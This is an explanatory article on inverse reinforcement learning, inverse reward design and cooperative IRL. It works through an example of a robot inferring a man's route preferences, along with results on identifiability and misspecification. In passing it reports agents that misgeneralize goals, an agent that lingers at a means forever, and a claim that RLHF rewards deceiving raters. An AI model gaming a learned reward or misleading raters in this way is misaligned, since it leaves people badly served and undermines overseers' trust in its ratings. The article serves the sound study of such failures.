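# How learned assumptions about human values fail in new situations: inverse reward design and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

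## Learning what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to specify that reward, which is hard outside games. In chess, a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It is much less clear what numbers would get a robot to scramble an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow from earlier work. A driver also has to balance many aims, and Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the trade-offs may be difficult to write down even when an expert can demonstrate them.

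IRL infers a reward function from such demonstrations. This is a rule that gives each situation or course of action a number for how good it is. An agent could instead copy the person's actions, but copying offers little guidance in situations the person never faced. A reward function applies there too, which is much of its appeal. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

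Demonstrations rarely determine what the reward is in new situations, because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) identified this as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The agent has to rely on assumptions to choose among these reward functions, and those assumptions can be wrong without anyone noticing.

### Decisions, rewards and features

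Most work on IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions taken step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also needs either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. IRL infers rewards from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning uses rewards to find a policy.

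Suppose a robot that will later carry a man's shopping watches him walk from the bus stop to his front door. The states are the places he can stand, and the actions are steps in each direction. He has two sensible routes. The gravel path takes four minutes, while cutting across the lawn takes two but means walking over three patches of grass.

Researchers often assume that the reward is linear in features, where a feature is some measurable property of a course of action. For a whole route ξ,

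r(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here φ lists the feature values and w lists the weights. If the features are minutes walked and patches of grass crossed, and each has weight −1, the path scores −4 and the lawn scores −2 − 3 = −5, so the man should take the path. If grass has weight 0, the path still scores −4 but the lawn scores −2, so he should cut across. Learning what he wants then means learning the weights.

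### From a choice to a belief about rewards

People do not always pick the best option, so the agent needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward leads to the person's actions. The usual one is noisy rationality (also "Boltzmann rationality"): the person chooses better options more often than worse ones, with probability rising exponentially in their value. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, the probability of choosing option c is

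P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person. The number β stands for how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. For tasks of many steps the agent scores whole routes in this way, or else scores each action by the total reward it leads to.

With two options and β = 1, the formula depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the man dislikes grass, the path's reward is 1 higher than the lawn's, and he takes the path with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. If he is indifferent to grass, the path's reward is 2 lower, and he takes it with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12.

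Now the robot sees him take the path. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise its belief in each possible reward:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r)·P(r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability the robot gave that reward before seeing the evidence, and P(r | c) is the posterior, the probability it gives afterwards. If the robot starts from even odds, one walk along the path raises the probability that he dislikes grass to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86, and a second walk raises it to 0.97. Other kinds of behaviour fit the same scheme. Jeon and colleagues treat a correction to a robot's movement, or a press of its off switch, as a choice from a set of options, and so as evidence about the reward.

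How fast the robot learns depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the first walk moves the robot's probability only to 0.54, while with β = 5 that walk makes it almost certain. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the model that assumes the least about a person beyond their choices being nearly optimal on average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other justifications, but also argues that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of human limits.

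The noise in people's choices can be interpreted in two ways. The early Bayesian version of IRL treats it as error. Economists have long used the same formula, Rawat and Rust explain, but they assume the person always picks the best option and only looks random because the observer cannot see everything the person is weighing. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice, but they affect what an assistant should do next, because it might reasonably correct an error but ought to respect a reason it cannot see.

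### Where a value assumption can sit

The robot reached 97% after two walks because it assumed a lot. A value assumption is anything an agent takes for granted, without conclusive evidence, about what a person wants or how their behaviour reflects what they want. These assumptions can be in the learned reward, the agent's model of the human, or the set of rewards it considers.

The learned reward contains an assumption about which features matter, and how much. Suppose the man avoids grass only because he dislikes wet shoes, and the robot watched him in a rainy November, when the grass was always wet and the gravel always dry. A weight of −1 on patches of grass then explains every walk as well as a weight of −1 on patches of wet ground. If the robot puts the weight on grass, nobody will notice the mistake until the path floods while the lawn, which is a little higher, has dried out. The robot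 will then carry the shopping along the flooded path instead of crossing the dry lawn.

The preferences a system infers from behaviour depend on how it assumes people make choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a diner who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. In one example, the diner ends up with doughnuts on two outings and at the café on a third. A noisily rational model infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The paper's model also allows for temptation, by letting the diner overvalue whatever is close at hand. From the same three outings, it gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. That is only slightly better than even, as expected from so few observations, but it reverses the first model's conclusion. The difference could matter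 a lot for an assistant that orders lunch the day before, when no doughnut is within reach.

The third place is the set of rewards the agent considers. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household scenario in which a person wants a robot arm to carry cups close to the table, and pushes the arm down to show it. The robot has no feature for distance to the table beyond avoiding collisions. Its posterior probabilities must still add up to one, so ordinary Bayesian updating credits the push to some other feature on its list. This is misspecification, an error in the model that leaves the agent with no correct hypothesis. According to Bobu and colleagues, methods that keep track of uncertainty fail here too, because they compare the hypotheses without testing whether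 any of them is correct. The shopping robot could have protected itself by considering both explanations of the man's walks, but the robot arm's list doesn't include the correct explanation.

These sources of error are not sharply separated. If the shopping robot had no way to represent wet ground, its mistake about shoes would come from the set of rewards it considers, not from the weights it learned.

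### What counts as a new situation

The training environment is the set of situations in which the agent observed the behaviour (or for which a designer wrote a reward function), and the test environment is where it later acts. In reinforcement learning, "out of distribution" usually means that some aspect of the environment has changed between the two, and with it the distribution of the agent's observations. For value assumptions, it is more useful to call a situation out of distribution only when it differs from those the agent learned from in a way that matters to what it learned. A bigger lawn is new but doesn't count, because minutes and wet grass still go together as they did before. The flooded path does count, even though everything in it is familiar, because it has wet ground without grass, and the two had always appeared together.

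An agent can also create the new situation itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees in a simulated world, where trees grew back faster the more of them were left. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared the trees completely in most copies of the world, creating a scarcity it had never met even though the rules had not changed. It then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned restraint.

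### Losing competence and keeping the wrong aim

An agent in a new setting may stop functioning, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues showed both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner through a 3D world full of obstacles. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward and could have avoided the loss by standing still.

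In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

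Some researchers argue that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because incompetence risks only accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Making the agent more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased model of the reward. Improving the world model makes the agent somewhat more competent, but also more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

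These experiments are related to the IRL problem but do not test it directly, because the designers supplied a correct reward function and the agents never inferred one from a person's behaviour. Both involve the same ambiguity, and Langosco and colleagues draw the comparison with IRL themselves. During training, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. An agent's "aim" is also partly an outside observer's description. The coin agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so "run to the right" does not capture everything it had learned. Still, the shopping robot on the flooded path fails in a similar way to the coin agent, since it walks well and a test of its walking would not reveal the problem.

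### Two alternatives to a single learned reward

The simplest way to use IRL is to pick the reward function that best explains the behaviour and then maximise that function. Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley, proposed alternatives.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL as a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what it is and the human has a reason to teach it.

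*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a proxy reward, the reward function a designer wrote down, which may leave out things that matter. In inverse reward design (IRD), the agent interprets the proxy in light of the training environment the designer had in mind, and treats it as evidence about the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants.

In both methods, the agent's goal is to do well according to a true reward that it cannot observe, and what it has learned so far is a belief about that reward. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to use this knowledge to pursue its goal of the people doing well, rather than to want coffee itself.

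Suppose the flood puts ten patches of wet ground on the path. A robot that has settled on the grass reward scores the path −4 and the dry lawn −5, so it wades along the path. A robot that considers the grass and wet-ground rewards equally likely also counts the wet-ground scores, which are −14 for the path and −2 for the lawn. Its average scores are −9 for the path and −3.5 for the lawn, so it crosses the lawn. It may do better still if it can ask the man first.

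Most of today's chat assistants use the single-reward approach. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers learn a reward function from people's ratings of responses and train the assistant to maximise it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) object in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF rewards deception, because raters can be fooled, and discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant, because it trains for highly rated single replies. In an assistance game, now the common name for CIRL, the assistant's score depends on the true reward, not the rating, so it gains nothing by misleading the user.

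Considering several possible rewards protects mainly against assumptions in the learned reward, but both methods still rely on a model of human behavior. A CIRL robot needs a model of how people act, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a robot that misunderstands how people communicate could serve them badly. IRD assumes that designers tend to write proxy rewards that work well in the training environment, and it has its own parameter β for how reliably they do so. Both methods also assign probabilities only to rewards in a set that someone chose beforehand.

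## What mathematics says ordinary behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose the shopping robot correctly models the man as noisily rational with β = 1. Even if it watches him walk home every day for years, it cannot find out why he prefers the path.

All those walks tell the robot only that the path's reward is 1 higher than the lawn's. In November the path costs him two extra minutes and spares him three patches of wet grass. So if the reward has one weight for minutes, one for grass and one for wet ground, the robot knows only that

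2·w(minutes) − 3·w(grass) − 3·w(wet) = 1

Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy this equation. Here are three of them, with the scores they give in November and in the flood (ten wet patches on the path, none on the lawn).

| What the man cares about | November: path, lawn | Flood: path, lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes grass (−1 per minute, −1 per patch of grass) | −4, −5 | −4, −5 |
| Dislikes wet ground (−1 per minute, −1 per wet patch) | −4, −5 | −14, −2 |
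| Enjoys walking (+0.5 per minute) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

In every row, the path has the highest score in November by 1, so no number of November walks can show which row is correct. This is called partial identifiability, where several reward functions explain the evidence equally well and more evidence of the same kind cannot distinguish them. In the flood, though, the best route differs between rows.

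The same thing happens whenever no combination of the differences in features between the man's old options reproduces the difference between two new ones. His behaviour is evidence only about those old differences, so one reward that fits every past choice favours the first new option, and another favours the second. If weights can be as large as we like, we can construct both rewards by starting with any reward that fits the past choices and changing its weights in a way that leaves every old comparison the same but alters the new one. A large enough change in one direction favours the first option, and a large enough change in the opposite direction favours the second. The simplest case is a feature that never varied. If every walk home left the eggs intact, the weight on broken eggs cancels out of every comparison, and whatever the robot believes about broken eggs comes from its prior.

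A person who never makes mistakes reveals even less, because the robot sees which option wins but not by how much. Ng and Russell analysed this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let a₁ be the action the person takes in state s. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every other action a,

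Σ P(s′ | s, a₁)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

where the sums run over possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the person collects from s′ onwards by carrying on as before. In other words, the person's action has to lead to places at least as good as any other action would. V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so doubling a reward that passes this test gives another that passes, and so does adding two of them together. A reward of zero everywhere passes too, since both sides are then 0.

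In that last case, the person may want nothing at all. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that no single experiment can rule this out if the observer assumes only that the person behaves optimally, since any behaviour is optimal for someone indifferent to everything. Ng and Russell avoided this result by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but it relies on an assumption about the person's values, since other rewards fit the behaviour equally well. Researchers still need such devices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which learns from several imperfect demonstrators, has to penalise constant rewards and then favour rewards under which the demonstrators do far better than a policy assumed to be much worse.

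### When actions start to lead somewhere else

Some ambiguity has nothing to do with which features the designer lists. Imagine a reward that pays the man a bonus for entering a place and takes it back when he leaves. Researchers call this potential shaping. For a step from state s to state s′,

r₂(s, a, s′) = r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ gives the size of the bonus in each state. Over a whole course of action the bonuses and refunds cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every option. So the best course of action doesn't change, and neither do the choice frequencies of a noisily rational person. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that, apart from multiplying by a positive number, this is the only kind of change that always preserves the best policy if you know nothing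 more about the environment.

In a particular environment, other changes to the reward also leave behaviour the same. Suppose the man has to choose the path before he can see whether his neighbour is out in the garden, and the neighbour is there half the time. Perhaps he enjoys a chat, and the path is worth 2 with the neighbour there and 0 otherwise, or perhaps he likes to be left alone, and the values are reversed. The path is worth 1 on average in both cases, so if the lawn is worth 0.5, both rewards predict exactly the same walks. Then the neighbour retires and is in the garden every day. Only a probability has changed, and everything in the new situation is familiar, but the path is now worth 2 to the sociable man, who should keep taking it, and 0 to the solitary one, who should cut across the lawn.

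This swap is called S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. It also covers outcomes that never happen in training. These have probability 0, so their rewards can be any number without affecting behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that within one environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when you can turn one into the other by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplying by a positive number. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then worked out what this means for the three usual models of human behaviour. In the first, people always act optimally, and in the second, they are noisily rational. In the third, maximal causal entropy, they maximise reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, which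 roughly captures a reluctance to rely on plans that a single slip would ruin.

With all three models, the ambiguity does no harm if the agent uses the learned reward in the original environment. If the transitions or the discount factor change, this is no longer guaranteed, even with a perfect human model and unlimited data. Changing only the agent's starting state is safe if the person's behaviour covered every state.

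Designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, but it can change what a robot does. Suppose a learned reward includes a shaping bonus of Φ = 100 for standing at the front gate, calculated for a discount factor of 0.9, and the robot later plans with 0.95. Entering the gate adds 90 points. Leaving it one step later subtracts 100, which counts as 95 after discounting. The two amounts no longer cancel, so the robot loses 5 points on each such visit and may take a detour that the man has no reason to want.

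Watching the same person under different conditions does help. On a dry summer day the lawn has grass but no wet ground. A man who dislikes grass still takes the path 73% of the time, while a man who dislikes wet ground takes it only 12% of the time, so a few dry days would probably be enough to tell them apart. Dry days would not distinguish the man who dislikes grass from the man who enjoys walking. That would require routes of different lengths. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives a general framework for how different sources of evidence can each remove some of the ambiguity.

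Because demonstrations are hard to collect, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which conditions to observe. Their method cycles through all the available conditions to get a reliable first estimate, then picks those that will most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. They prove that the resulting reward transfers to any transitions, and that the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on how many conditions were available. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's negative result, which concerns evidence from a single environment. The method requires conditions that differ enough from one another and that somebody can arrange. Waiting for a dry day is easy, but nobody could stage many of the situations people worry about.

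### Acting when several rewards remain

Most existing methods still choose a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that nothing justifies that choice and that these methods don't estimate how large a loss it could cause. They propose keeping every reward that fits the evidence (the feasible set) and choosing the action whose worst loss across that set is smallest. The loss under a given reward is the best available score minus the chosen action's score.

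With the three rewards from the table, crossing the lawn in the flood loses 1 point if the man dislikes grass or enjoys walking, and nothing if he dislikes wet ground. Wading loses 12 points if he dislikes wet ground, and nothing otherwise. The robot should cross the lawn, because that loses at most 1 point, while wading could lose 12. Lazzati and Metelli call the smaller worst-case loss, here 1, the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. If it is too large, the designer knows before deployment that the robot needs more evidence.

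This protection depends on which rewards the robot counts as possible. The robot might also consider a fourth man, who strongly dislikes grass (−5), likes wet ground (+4) and gives each minute −1 as before. His tastes are strange, but they fit the November walks perfectly. In the flood he scores the path at 36 and the lawn at −17, so crossing the lawn could now lose 53 points, and the robot should wade instead. The rewards must be limited somehow, because otherwise every policy's worst loss is infinite, but it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

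Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make this criticism themselves in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They regard picking an arbitrary reward as too optimistic and preparing for the worst one as often too cautious, so they try averaging instead. Averaging is also convenient. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, and they derive a formula for that average.

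Averaging over rewards requires deciding how much weight to give each one. They show that the obvious choice, treating every reward with values between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before any evidence arrives. Their own priors avoid that bias, but are designed for someone who knows nothing about the person. Most designers know something, such as that few people enjoy wading through water to carry their shopping home.

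### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the robot has known exactly how the man's wants produce his actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who must infer both the wants and how they produce actions. They call the link between the two a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, with all the person's biases and limitations built in. Explaining a policy π means finding a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

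They also give the observer complete knowledge of the person's policy. The observer can already predict what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer can't teach it anything. Even so, for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy.

Suppose the man fumbles his keys and drops them down a drain. A sensible explanation is that he wanted to keep them and is clumsy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that fit everything he does just as well.

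In the fully rational explanation, the reward is 1 for whatever the man does in each state and 0 for anything else, and he always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This implies that he wanted to lose his keys and could not have done better in life. In the fully anti-rational explanation, the reward is −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and he always picks the worst action, so a helpful robot should make him do almost anything other than what he does now. In the indifferent explanation, his reward is 0 everywhere and he would behave the same way whatever he wanted, so the robot has no reason to fish out the keys or do anything else.

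The planner and the reward in the sensible explanation can also both be reversed. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the same behaviour. In this version the man wants the opposite of everything he seems to want, but his planning is so bad that it usually gets him the opposite of what he wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these contrived ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Any pair that explains the man's behaviour is enough to generate his policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, so it is close to as simple as an explanation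 can be. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so it is about as simple.

This reasoning assumes a programming language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly. In a language built for the purpose, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. The reasoning also doesn't establish that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how big each mistake is, in far more detail than people realise. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and some change their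 minds when they hear an argument. Behaviour alone doesn't settle these disagreements, so on this argument a sensible explanation must include extra information, which makes it longer.

If every reward with values between −1 and 1 remains possible, then for any policy the agent chooses, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any of these rewards.

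It is still possible to learn what people want. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions": beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. One such assumption is that a man who drops his keys didn't mean to. An engineer can build these assumptions into a robot, and assuming noisy rationality is already one attempt, but behaviour alone can't confirm that the engineer chose the right ones.

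### Ways to misread a person

The degenerate explanations are extreme, and no engineer would choose them on purpose. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans list more ordinary errors. An observer can be wrong about what actions a person can take, what information they have, or what their long-term plans are.

If a robot wrongly believes that someone could have done something, it may infer that they were determined not to do it. It may also be unclear what counts as an action. Suppose someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the punch an ordinary action treats it as evidence of what the pilot values, and the robot can't check the label because it never observes the mental process behind the punch.

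Errors about what a person knows are probably more common. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the robot assumes they knew it was closed, it will conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a model that leaves out forgetting will infer that someone who keeps forgetting their password enjoys resetting it.

Long-term plans are hard to infer because a wrong model can still predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the plan could be right every day, but a small error elsewhere in it could bring its accuracy below 99%. A designer who compares the two on accuracy would then choose the wrong one. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the chosen model predicts that the person will ignore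 it and carry on with the boring work.

They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to Alice than the effort. When Alice finally did the work, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as noise. A second model allowed for people who give extra weight to the present, and it never gave a high probability that Alice didn't care. An assistant using the first model might have cancelled the task on day six.

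Better predictions would have helped with Alice, but not with Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. The assumption that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a huge range of imaginary situations. But he may still be addicted and in denial, and an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. Bob is an everyday example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which an observer could know everything a person would do and still not know what that person wants.

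### Which errors leave the reward intact

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors an agent can tolerate. Skalse and Abate work this out for the three usual models, assuming unlimited data. They consider an agent that fits its model to the behaviour of a person who actually follows a different one, and ask whether the learned reward has the same optimal policies in that environment as the person's true reward.

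The noisily rational model does fairly well here. It gets the best policies right exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The exact frequencies don't matter, because the model gives the highest value to whatever the person does most. Many clumsy or distracted people would meet this condition. The diner would not if they really prefer the café, because temptation makes them stop for doughnuts more often.

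Ranking all policies correctly, and not just finding the best, is much harder. The person then has to be noisily rational too, and the agent can be wrong only about β. Suppose the man is half asleep at breakfast, with β = 0.2, and chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time. On the way home he is alert, with β = 1, and chooses the path over the lawn 73% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 throughout concludes that both preferences are worth 1 point. It will correctly serve him coffee and take the path. But at β = 0.2, choosing coffee 73% of the time means that coffee is worth 5 points more than tea. If he can get coffee only by cutting across the lawn, the robot will judge the two options equally good, when he would happily cross.

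The other human models are more fragile. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error, and maximal causal entropy tolerates only a wrong value for its randomness parameter when the agent needs the full ranking. Under nearly every human model, an agent with the wrong discount factor or transition rule may learn a reward whose best policies are wrong. Errors in the discount factor are worrying because it can be hard to infer from a person's behaviour.

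Restricting the set of rewards, for instance to those that are linear in some features, mostly does not change these results. One exception is when the reward is non-zero for only a single transition. The discount factor then does not affect which policy is best, so an error in it does no harm.

### A means valued as an end

Ordinary reward learning can mistake a means for an end, and we can show mathematically how this error in the human model leads to bad behaviour. Suppose another Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy, in which case vegetables are a means (an instrumental goal) and health is the end (a terminal goal). An assistant that can offer only these two foods can serve vegetables without knowing which is true. If healthy ice cream became available, the assistant would need to know, because an Alice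 who ate vegetables only for her health would then prefer the ice cream.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give this example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and trace the error to the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons, in which people see two short stretches of behaviour and say which is better. The method assumes that people add up the reward within each stretch, but people also consider where each stretch is heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if the stretches are single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the value of each state, including everything good that will follow from it, and outputs this as the reward. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

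Mixing in even a little value can be disastrous. Their example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, a means worth −1 and an end worth a large amount, say 100. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching the means at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the end, which always sends it back to waiting. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns 99 per cycle of 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 per step.

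The value of the means is about 97 points higher than that of the waiting state, because the end comes next. A learned reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value therefore gives the means a reward of about 1.94, when its true reward is −1. Under this learned reward, an agent that stops at the means collects 1.94 per step, and one that keeps moving collects only 1.00. So the agent stops there for good, and the person gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, the agent begins to prefer stopping when value makes up about 2% of the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to get back to.

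A good demonstration would not reveal the mistake, because a person pursuing the end never lingers at the means. The mistake does no harm until an agent discovers that it can have the means without the end. Two features of the environment make this likely: rewarding states that the agent cannot visit often, and states of high value but low reward where it can stay indefinitely.

Potential shaping and mixing value into the reward both give an agent extra reward for getting closer to a goal. Potential shaping is harmless because it subtracts the extra reward when the agent moves away and adds nothing when the agent stands still. When value is mixed into the reward, the agent receives the extra reward again at every step.

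Something like this happened in an earlier experiment, where researchers trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. The system gets no more reward once a cured patient leaves, so it might keep asking for one-minute efforts forever. A company would surely notice and patch this, but the next version could get stuck on another means to the goal.

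### How often the bad cases arise

These theorems show that failures are possible, and sometimes how bad they can be, but not how common they are. To prove that a learned reward may not transfer, Skalse and Abate need only one bad reward among all those that fit the observed behaviour. Their 2023 analysis also counts any change in the best policies as a failure, however small the loss.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong discount factor or transition rule would lead to only slightly wrong policies. They later used a measure of distance between rewards that limits how much an agent can lose. They found that even mild errors in the discount factor or transition rule can make the learned reward very wrong, though the result doesn't show that they always do.

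Theorems about how often reward learning succeeds would need a probability for each reward a person might have. Skalse and Abate sketch such a result. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards with 95% probability, the agent always chooses from that set when it can, and its model of human behaviour leads to the right answer for every reward in the set. Then the agent learns an equivalent reward at least 95% of the time. Researchers would still have to find out which rewards are likely and how people with those rewards behave.

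There is no reason to think that the Google Maps system avoided these ambiguities, yet its routes improved, presumably because its new trips were much like the old ones. We can calculate mathematically that the man could lose 12 points if the shopping robot wades, but not how often the path floods or how many people who avoid lawns do so only to protect their shoes.

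## How cooperative inverse reinforcement learning analyses assumptions about the person

In the examples so far, the man walks home as if the robot were not there. If he knows that it is watching and will soon carry his shopping, he has a reason to behave differently. On a dry day he might go out of his way to cross the lawn to show that he doesn't mind walking on grass. A robot that assumes he is walking home as usual would conclude that he enjoys it. CIRL treats the man's behaviour and the robot's interpretation of it as a single problem.

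### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game between a human and a robot by these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, which both players can see
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- Θ, a set of reward parameters θ, where θ stands for what the human wants and only the human can see it
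- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

At each step, each player sees the state, acts, and sees what the other did. The robot's choices can depend on all the states and actions so far, but it never sees θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

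The definition of CIRL assumes that the human knows θ (which some critics of CIRL doubt), that θ never changes, and that the human sees everything in the state that the robot sees. It also assumes that the human knows the robot's prior, and so can work out what the robot believes at every step.

### Why the robot needs only its posterior

Cooperative games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must track what the other might have seen and might believe. In CIRL, the human's only private information is θ, and the robot has none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a single-agent problem.

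A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "take the path if you dislike grass, and cross the lawn if you dislike wet ground". The human takes the action that the rule assigns to the real θ. The coordinator sees this action and revises its probabilities for the possible values of θ.

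The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state. The full state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| states, however long the game lasts. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. In a POMDP, the best action depends only on the agent's current probabilities for the hidden part of the state. The coordinator knows exactly what the robot knows, so these probabilities are the robot's posterior. Therefore, some optimal pair of policies uses nothing from the past except that posterior.

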